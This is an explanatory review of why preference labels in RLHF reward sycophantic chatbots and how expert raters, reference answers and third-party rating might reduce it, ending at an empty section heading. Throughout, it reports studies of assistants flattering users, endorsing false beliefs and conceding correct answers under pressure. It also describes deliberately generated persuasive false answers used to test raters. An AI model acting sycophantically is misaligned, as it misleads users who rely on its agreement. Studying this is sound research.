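# Expert raters, more time, verification tools, reference answers and third-party rating as remedies for preference labels that reward sycophancy

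## How preference labels come to reward agreeable wrong answers

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user even though the facts or sound judgment call for correction. For example, if a user writes that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for a comment, a sycophantic chatbot agrees and supplies a reason instead of explaining that sunlight is white outside the atmosphere. Sycophancy does the most harm when the user cannot easily check the answer, as with a medical question or a long proof, because the user then takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence.

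Chatbots' sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers ask people to compare a chatbot's answers and record which is better. These records, called preference labels, help determine the scores later used to steer the chatbot. If raters sometimes choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that is correct, the chatbot becomes more likely to favour agreement too. To counter this, the people who design the labelling can replace the user as rater with a third party who has no stake in the conversation, hire domain experts, allow more time per item, supply fact-checking tools, or show raters a reference answer already verified as correct. Few experiments have tested these changes on sycophancy itself, and much of the evidence for each comes from studies of raters' accuracy in general.

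### From a label to a chatbot's behaviour

The usual procedure for training on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. For each prompt in a further set, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, an optimiser adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 model until its answers earned high numbers, with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting version.

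The reward model's numbers come from a simple assumption about choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a rater chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training picks the scores that best fit the raters' choices. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in score as the log-odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. The difference is 0 for an even split, about 0.41 for a 60–40 split, and about 4.6 for a 99–1 split.

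Nothing in this process checks whether an answer is true, so truth affects the labels only if raters take it into account. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. He also lists sycophancy among the biases that developers' rating criteria usually leave out. Raters' judgments are noisy too. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

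Developers have differed over whether the person who chooses between answers also writes the prompt. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, and had to guess what the customer wanted. Anthropic's crowdworkers held the conversation themselves and chose which reply to continue it with (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) likewise had annotators write a prompt and then choose between two responses to it. Outsiders know much less about the newest models. Lambert notes that the balance between human labels and AI-generated labels is unknown, so most public evidence about human labels comes from older datasets.

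### The study that tied sycophancy to labels

The founding study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. For example, when a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Since all five assistants had been trained on human feedback, the researchers then looked for the cause in the preference labels.

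"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzes 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, better written, more empathetic or more assertive, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature was coded as +1, 0 or −1, and a Bayesian logistic regression used the 23 values to predict which answer the human had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of the pairs held back from the fit. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did only slightly better, at about 72%.

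No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances, so the labels rewarded both agreement and accuracy. This is a problem only on prompts where an accurate answer would contradict the user's beliefs.

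The raters had written the prompts themselves, and they still favoured agreement even though Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. However, the regression doesn't separate harmful agreement from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two and found that preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones, and that this was often where agreement was appropriate.

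The relevant case for sycophancy is narrower than either analysis. A user holds a false belief, and raters choose between an answer that endorses it and one that corrects it. The agreement win rate is the share of these mixed pairs in which raters choose the endorsing answer. Sharma and colleagues built a set of mixed pairs from 266 misconceptions. About half came from the TruthfulQA benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" is at the easiest level, and the belief that the sun is yellow is at the hardest.

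Each misconception came with a bare correction ("I don't think that's right."), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer. To produce the sycophantic answer, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 versions, and a reward model picked the best. This was meant to imitate what a highly capable but sycophantic chatbot might one day produce, so the results cover a hard case and are weak evidence about everyday pairs of answers.

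The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction included an explanation, but at the hardest level it still scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of misconceptions. This difference matters for designing such tests, because comparing a sycophantic answer with a bare correction measures a preference for explanation as much as a preference for agreement.

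Five human crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one that corrected the user with an explanation, for 1,330 judgments in all. The instructions forbade them to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. This trend is the most important result because the raters were not the users who held the belief, so they had no embarrassment to avoid. The likeliest explanation is that they lacked the knowledge or had a misconception of their own. The difficulty scale is crude, though. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so several of the levels differ very little. The researchers also acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may be correct.

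The same study gives a rough estimate of how much perfect labels would have helped. The researchers drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the highest-scoring one. At the hardest level, the answer chosen by Claude 2's reward model was sycophantic in about 75% of cases. With a hypothetical reward model that always picks a truthful answer if one is available, the figure was about 25%. No rater could have corrected those remaining cases, because the model had written no truthful answer to choose.

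Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to sycophancy alongside preference labels. Optimising against its reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while picking the top-scoring answer from a batch reduced others. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". Each remedy listed above either gives the rater some aid or finds a better rater.

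### How training magnifies a small tilt

A 6-point effect, or an agreement win rate a little over half, sounds tolerable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out why it may not be. They start from the standard description of the last training step, in which the optimiser maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That problem has an exact solution:

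trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × score).

Here β is the strength of optimisation. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high scores. (Ouyang and colleagues instead use β for the weight on the penalty, so a larger β there means weaker optimisation.) Training therefore multiplies the odds of each answer by an exponential of its score. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common after training exactly when agreeing answers have a larger multiplier, on average, than answers that don't agree.

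The effect of optimisation therefore depends on how agreeing answers score relative to correcting ones, and only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, provide information about this. A comparison between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, shows only which of the two raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the bias of a set of labels on a given prompt using mixed pairs alone. They convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer in each pair into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the gap in mean score between agreeing and correcting answers. A little optimisation increases agreement with the false belief when the average is positive and reduces it when the average is negative.

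Suppose all answers that endorse the false belief share one score, all answers that correct it share another, the starting model endorses the belief half the time, and the strength is 5. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by (p/(1 − p))⁵, where p is the agreement win rate.

| Agreement win rate | Log-odds | Multiplier on the odds | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 7.6 | 88% |
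| 52% | +0.08 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.37 | 27% |

The strength of 5 is arbitrary. At a strength of 1, the trained model in this example agrees exactly as often as raters choose agreement, which is 60% of the time. Any strength above 1 exaggerates the raters' majority, whether that majority favors agreement or disagreement.

The middle row matters most to buyers of labels. A remedy that lowers the agreement win rate from 60% to 52% removes four-fifths of the excess over an even split and would look like a success in any report on label quality, but training still makes the chatbot more sycophantic. The remedy has to bring the rate below 50% before training makes the chatbot less sycophantic.

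The effect also depends on the starting model. If it endorses the belief only 1% of the time, a win rate of 60% raises that to about 7%, a large relative increase but a small absolute one. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears where the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user says. Biased labels therefore have their effect mainly on hard prompts, where the model wavers. Judging by the misconception experiment, raters also do worst on these prompts.

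#### Rare, strong preferences

The rule about crossing one half holds in the example because all answers within a group are alike. When answers vary, as real ones do, the average win rate can be above one half while the average log-odds is negative, or the reverse. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Endorsement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because a 1% win rate has log-odds of about −4.6. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement.

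Strong optimisation brings a different hazard, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose that 19 in 20 answers endorsing a false belief win 40% of their comparisons with answers that don't, and that the twentieth is persuasive enough to win 80%. Endorsing answers then win only 42% of mixed pairs, and their average log-odds of winning is about −0.32, so both summaries of the labels look healthy. But if the starting model endorses the belief half the time, training at strength 5 produces a model that endorses it 98% of the time, because nearly all its answers are now of the persuasive kind. These numbers are made up to illustrate a general result in the paper, but Sharma and colleagues did select for the most persuasive flattery, and their crowdworkers found it hard to reject. An audit that samples ordinary endorsing answers could miss these persuasive answers.

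The theorem may also fail in practice, because human choices need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a small case with four answers in which the measured bias is positive (about 0.32) but the fitted scores favour correction. They also prove that the sign of the bias matches the direction the reward model favours when the bias is large enough relative to the model's error on mixed pairs. When preferences are split almost evenly, the sign of the average bias is therefore weak evidence of what the reward model favours.

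They tested the prediction on three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, a factual question with some added pressure from the user, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it, then compared the mean scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The two kinds of answer were generated with different instructions, so some of the gap in scores may reflect tone, and the results may not hold for the much larger reward models that deployed systems often use. Still, the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, which suggests that a designer should identify the sizeable minority where they don't. The paper also derives a penalty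 on agreement that would prevent the amplification without changing the labels.

### Three causes, and what each remedy can change

Why would a rater choose the endorsing answer in a mixed pair? There are at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The rater may not know which answer is true. They then have to judge by fluency, confidence and detail, and a well-written wrong answer can have all three.

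A rater may also share the user's false belief. This is worse than ignorance, because such a rater will, in good faith and somewhat reliably, pick the answer that endorses the belief. Users who rate answers to their own prompts share any misconception they wrote into them. For that reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from a prompt's author produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters.

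A rater may also know that the agreeable answer is wrong and choose it anyway, because it is kinder or spares someone embarrassment.

Adding more raters of the same kind fixes none of these problems, because a majority vote amplifies whatever lean the raters already have. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the endorsing answer, a majority vote of five independent raters chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the vote chooses it 41% of the time. Checks on agreement between raters won't catch the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when raters work under the same conditions, a bias they share doesn't reduce their agreement. The same must be true of a popular misconception.

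A simple formula puts the three causes together. Let k be the chance that the rater knows the truth about the item, s the chance of choosing the endorsing answer despite knowing, and a the chance of choosing it when ignorant or mistaken. Then

agreement win rate = k·s + (1 − k)·a.

Ignorance lowers k. A shared belief also lowers k and pushes a towards 1. A liking for supportive answers raises s and probably a. The table below applies the formula to three arrangements. The values of k, s and a are invented to show how the parts interact; no study has measured them. The last column applies the result to the earlier example, in which the starting model agrees half the time and optimisation has strength 5.

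| Who rates | k | s | a | Agreement win rate | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 98% |
| A third party | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A third party with a reference answer | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22 | under 1% |

Having a third party rate answers instead of the user is meant to lower s and a. The third party has no pride invested in the belief and is less likely to hold it, but knows no more about the subject, so k doesn't change. Domain experts, extra time, fact-checking tools and reference answers are all meant to raise k, at very different prices. Experts already have the knowledge, time and tools give ordinary raters the chance to acquire it, and a reference answer supplies it. None of the four is meant to lower s. A rater who knows the truth and still prefers the comforting answer will prefer it even when shown a reference answer,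 unless the instructions or the form of the question also change.

How much knowledge is enough depends on a and s. If s is under one half and a is over it, the win rate falls below one half once k exceeds (a − ½)/(a − s). The invented user would have to know the truth on more than 75% of items, and the invented third party on more than 25%. With these numbers, changing the rater makes any later gain in knowledge more effective, which is a reason to change the rater first if doing so is cheap. If s is above one half and a is at least as high as s, no amount of knowledge will bring the win rate below one half. This is most likely with social sycophancy, the undue validation of a user's conduct or self-image, where there is often no factual answer to know and k loses most of its meaning.

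Because the formula averages over prompts, it can underestimate sycophancy when win rates vary between them. The third party's average win rate would still be 0.48 if all the raters knew the truth on 30% of the prompts and none of them knew it on the other 70%. But the win rate would be 0.2 on the familiar prompts and 0.6 on the unfamiliar ones. If the reward model learns each prompt's win rate separately, training then drives agreement close to zero on the familiar prompts and up to 88% on the others. Overall, the chatbot would endorse false beliefs about 62% of the time, compared with 40% if every prompt had a win rate of 0.48.

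## Measuring how often labels favour wrong agreement

Developers rarely know why their raters choose agreeable answers, but they can use their existing labels to measure how often this happens. They should measure it the same way before and after any change to the labelling, since a change that makes raters more accurate overall may improve their accuracy only a little on pairs in which the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of three public datasets is a good template.

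### The audit

1. Find the prompts that contain a claim. It may concern the world, a moral question, or the user's own character or work. If a prompt contains no claim, there is nothing for an answer to agree with.
2. Label each claim's validity without looking at which answer the rater chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid (the evidence refutes it), unsupported, contested (experts disagree), value-based or religious, and unverifiable, such as "My boss yelled at me today".
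3. Score how far each answer agrees. Their scale runs from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Omitting a needed caveat scores 4 and implicit validation 5, so the scale catches an answer that goes along with a false premise without ever endorsing it.
4. Keep the pairs in which one answer endorses the claim and the other challenges it, and compute how often raters chose the endorsement. Do this separately for valid, invalid and contested claims.

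For invalid claims, the result is the agreement win rate, and it should be well below one half. For valid claims, the same share should be high, because agreeing with a user who is right is accurate. Contested claims have no correct share, but if raters prefer agreement whichever side the user takes, they are rewarding agreement itself. Value-based and unverifiable claims should be counted separately, because many of them raise questions of social sycophancy.

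The rate at which raters choose agreement, averaged over all claims, can rise even when a remedy works. Suppose 80% of the pairs involve valid claims, where raters choose agreement 75% of the time, and 20% involve invalid ones, where they choose it 60% of the time. The average is 72%. If a remedy raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 45%, the average rises to 73%, and the remedy appears to have made the labels slightly more sycophantic.

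Continuing to measure labels on valid claims also guards against the opposite failure, in which raters learn to reward contradiction. Raters currently resist this, and a remedy shouldn't weaken that resistance. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons where exactly one answer wrongly challenged the user, voters chose the other answer about three times in four, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counts.

### Who wrote the prompts and who rated the answers

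The three datasets come from different settings. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Its crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as choosing answers "as if they had written the requests". Anthropic vetted its regular workers on their writing, not the accuracy of their labels. The detailed instructions told workers to fact-check the model, but the researchers didn't expect much checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

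*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free public website where visitors type any prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. They then vote for one answer or press "tie" or "both are bad". This is the clearest case of user rating among the three because the voters bring their own questions, whereas a paid crowdworker may type a claim just to see how the model responds.

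The third dataset is Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Paid annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and every later message. The researchers told annotators to rely on their own opinions and not to let news articles or other sources of information influence them.

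In all three datasets, raters judged replies to prompts they had written themselves, except for Community Alignment's prepared openings, so differences between the datasets can't show what a third party would have chosen. Comparing the prepared openings with the annotators' own would be an easy first test, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' checks on parts of the dataset don't include it. The test would be weak anyway, because Zhang and colleagues had a model write the prepared prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical health and misinformation, where false beliefs are most likely to matter.

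### What the audit found

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those with at least one claim, about 42,000 in all. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then labelled the claims and scored the answers. Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

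| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that human labels encourage flattery less broadly than many people suppose, since much of the preference for validating answers arose where agreement was appropriate. The clearest exception is in Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that validated invalid moral claims. Users who seemed closed to criticism also tended to prefer validating answers more strongly.

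However, these gaps understate what matters for training because they include ties, where both answers were equally agreeable. Ties made up 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. The study also flags individual answers that agree when they should not. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer was flagged in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. The difference is only 2.4 points, but raters chose the flagged answer in 58% of the comparisons with exactly one flagged answer (8.8 out of 15.2), which are roughly the mixed pairs. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment.

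Sampling error on the first two figures is about 2 percentage points either way, so both are probably above 50%. In the earlier worked example with optimisation of strength 5, a win rate of 58% would raise endorsement of the false belief from 50% to 83%.

The findings also fit better with Sharma and colleagues' than they first appear to. Unlike the earlier regression, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for tone or writing quality, so part of each gap may reflect a preference for warmer or better-written answers. The researchers also suggest that if most claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn to score agreement highly in general. They recommend checking each slice and reweighting the data so that labels for cases needing correction don't mostly reward agreement. They didn't train a model on these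 labels, so the effect of reweighting is unknown.

The figures for individual slices are uncertain because the table includes any slice with more than 100 comparisons and gives no margins of error. For a slice near that minimum, with half its comparisons tied, the margin would be about 13 points either way. The +23.4 would still be above zero with that margin, but the +3.4 and −2.3 might not differ from zero. When users made an invalid claim but were open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment, the reverse of the order for moral claims. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, though the first figure is based on 375 comparisons.

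Community Alignment has a small overall gap, but it differs from the other datasets in its prompts, answers, instructions, pay and raters, so only an experiment can show which of these differences explain the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative annotators and more varied answers may better capture people's dislike of undue validation. But Zhang and colleagues had one model write most of the candidate answers with instructions to express diverse values, so the answers may have differed more in outlook than in how far they agreed with the user.

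### Errors in the automatic grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against human labels twice. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, discussed their disagreements, and then settled their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 answers (92%). It also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further items that were not among its examples.

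In all 24 disagreements in the larger check, the grader flagged an answer that most of the humans considered acceptable. It wrongly flagged 14% of the acceptable answers this way, and missed none of the 131 answers that the majority had flagged. When the researchers later compared graders on the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena data, the default grader flagged 42% of answers. If it wrongly flagged 14% of acceptable answers there too, nearly a quarter of its flags were mistaken.

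Mistakes like these can hide a successful remedy. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer in 45% of true mixed pairs, but a quarter of the pairs that the grader treats as mixed contain two acceptable answers, one of them warmer. If raters choose the warmer answer in 70% of those pairs, the measured win rate will be 51%.

The researchers had two other models regrade the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, in only 54 to 61% of pairs. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the overall result is fairly secure, but a result for a small subset could depend on the choice of grader.

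A grader may also make the same mistake as the user and label a false claim valid, so the pair won't be counted. This is most likely on hard claims, where raters need the most help. People should therefore check a random sample from each validity class, including claims labelled valid and answers the grader didn't flag. The rater's choice should be hidden from both them and the grader.

### Designing a pilot

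An audit of existing labels shows whether there is a problem, but testing a remedy requires an experiment in which raters under the old and new arrangements judge the same mixed pairs at the same time. Comparing last year's labels with this year's isn't enough, because raters change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena votes to argue that people's standards for chatbots have risen. Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

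Each pair should contain a claim that people have confirmed is false, an answer endorsing it, and a correction of similar length and tone that explains the error. Some of the endorsing answers should be as persuasive as the developer can make them, since optimisation will push the model towards such answers. A smaller set of pairs with valid claims will show whether raters have started rewarding contradiction.

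The developer then assigns raters to conditions at random. Expertise can't be assigned, so when the conditions compare types of rater, the developer instead randomises the pairs each rater sees and their order. Each rater should work in only one condition, because someone who has seen a reference answer can't forget it when judging the same pair without one. Conditions should differ by one change at a time, with everything else fixed, including the wording of the question and whether raters may declare a tie. If a developer hires experts and also doubles the time per item, the developer can't tell which change lowered the win rate. The order of the two answers should be random.

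#### How many pairs

For a comparison of two win rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of judgments in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a fall from 55% to 45% requires 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 pairs per condition, with one judgment per pair.

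| Fall in agreement win rate | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 170 |
| 55% to 45% | 390 |
| 60% to 52% | 600 |
| 55% to 50% | 1,560 |

These numbers are enough to detect a fall, but a developer also needs to know whether the new rate is below 50%. If the true rate is 45%, the developer needs about 780 judgments in the new condition for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%. A pilot with 390 could easily show that a remedy lowers the rate but fail to show that the new rate is below that threshold.

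The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but judgments by the same rater tend to resemble each other, as do judgments of the same pair. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between a rater's judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and 390 judgments become 760. It is therefore better to have many raters judge a few pairs each than to have a few raters judge many. Using the same pairs in both conditions reduces the required number, because some pairs are hard under any arrangement and comparing results pair by pair removes that variation. If outcomes for the same pair have a correlation of 0.3 across conditions, 390 falls to about 270 before adjusting for the correlation between each rater's judgments.

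### Inconsistent raters

Some judgments carry no information because the rater would have answered differently on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such judgments in two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, they found 683 cases where one person had scored nearly identical items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

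These rates don't carry over directly to choices between two answers, because choosing doesn't require raters to remember how they used a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But mixed pairs with a persuasive false answer are less clear-cut, so a pilot should measure how consistently raters judge them.

Random choices pull a win rate towards 50%. If raters guess on 20% of pairs, a true rate of 60% appears as 58%, and a true fall from 55% to 45% appears as a fall from 54% to 46%, which takes about 610 judgments per condition to detect instead of 390. Guessing can also make an ineffective remedy look effective. If a tedious fact-checking task leaves the raters' underlying preference at 60% but exhausts them so much that they guess half the time, the measured rate falls to 55%. Guessing alone can't take the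 rate below 50%, which is another reason to use a fall below that level as the test of success.

An inexpensive way to detect inconsistent labels is to show each rater a few pairs again in a later session, with the answers in the opposite order, and a few others with the wording changed. If raters guess on a fixed share of pairs and are consistent on the rest, they will contradict themselves on half of the guessed pairs. Agreement of 90% between the two sessions would then suggest guessing on about 20% of pairs. Screening raters by background can't replace this check, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

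It is less obvious how to handle inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators are biased in one direction, though the scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Since removing raters can change the result this much, a developer should fix the exclusion rule before seeing any win rates and report the results with and without it. Excluding inconsistent raters will not remove those who share the user's misconception, because they choose the same wrong answer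 every time.

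## Having third parties rate instead of the user

Most raters in the public datasets judged replies to messages they had written themselves. In third-party rating, one person writes the message and someone else, with no stake in the conversation, chooses the better reply. The case for this is strong in theory, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of its effect on sycophancy. The evidence comes instead from studies of how users rate, studies of how outsiders rate, and one well-documented failure at OpenAI.

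### Why a prompt's author may judge badly

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that models become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own prompts than when third parties do. Their reasoning rests on what they call self-agreement, a rater's preference for the answer that matches the rater's own belief. A user who sincerely states a false belief holds it, whereas an independent rater is only as likely to hold it as anyone else in the rater pool.

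If raters favor answers that endorse their own false beliefs, how much third-party rating helps depends on how common the belief is. As an invented example, suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the answer endorsing it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time. When users who hold the belief rate, the endorsing answer wins 80% of the time. When third parties rate, and a share b of them hold the belief, its win rate is 0.3 + 0.5b. That gives 35% if one rater in ten holds the belief and 65% if seven in ten do. The rate falls below 50% only if fewer than 40% of raters hold the belief. Third parties should therefore help most with errors peculiar to one user, such as a calculation mistake or a private theory, and least with popular myths.

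Third-party rating also changes what a reward model can learn from raters' mistakes. For example, some users might write that a useless supplement works and others that it doesn't. If these users rate the answers themselves, both groups will prefer the answer that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn from such data that agreement is good in general, even though the data cover both sides. Independent raters who wrongly believe in the supplement will prefer the answer that says it works, whichever side the user took. The reward model then learns something false about the supplement, but it is less likely to learn a habit of agreeing that carries over to other subjects.

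### How users rate agreeable assistants

Users tend to give agreeable assistants good ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one chatbot. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no added instructions. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss with one version three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. On five-point scales, users rated the objective version about 0.8 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.6 less satisfying and 0.5 less trustworthy.

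The objective version was also the most reliable in separate automated tests. On a benchmark in which a user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, it finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. Users' ratings of the baseline and the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly, so a developer relying on satisfaction scores like these would not have noticed the drop from 60% to 9%.

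However, the policy questions had no right answer, so the participants weren't preferring falsehood to truth. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which change lowered the ratings. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the same four versions on emails they had written. The objective version led them to add more words than the mildly sycophantic one did, but the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably.

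*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on social sycophancy in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the affirming chatbot rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, its capability and reliability 8% higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. The two groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that the affirmed users didn't notice the slant.

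Part of the gap in ratings may be a fair reaction to undeserved blame, though. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, then told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice,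 and those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Users' preference for sycophancy seems to last. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users kept rating the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral one. By the end, they also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70), an effect that a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation can't measure.

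There is also evidence that open flattery puts people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read fictional conflicts at work or at home, followed by chatbot answers at five levels from critical to fawning. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive levels and were lower for both critical and sycophantic answers. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared affirmation only with blame, but it does suggest that moderate sycophancy is the kind most likely to win users' votes.

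All these studies put participants in the user's position, in either a real or an imagined conversation, and none had outsiders rate the same answers. They show that users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, at least on personal and political subjects, but not how much of this effect would disappear if third parties did the rating.

### How outsiders rate

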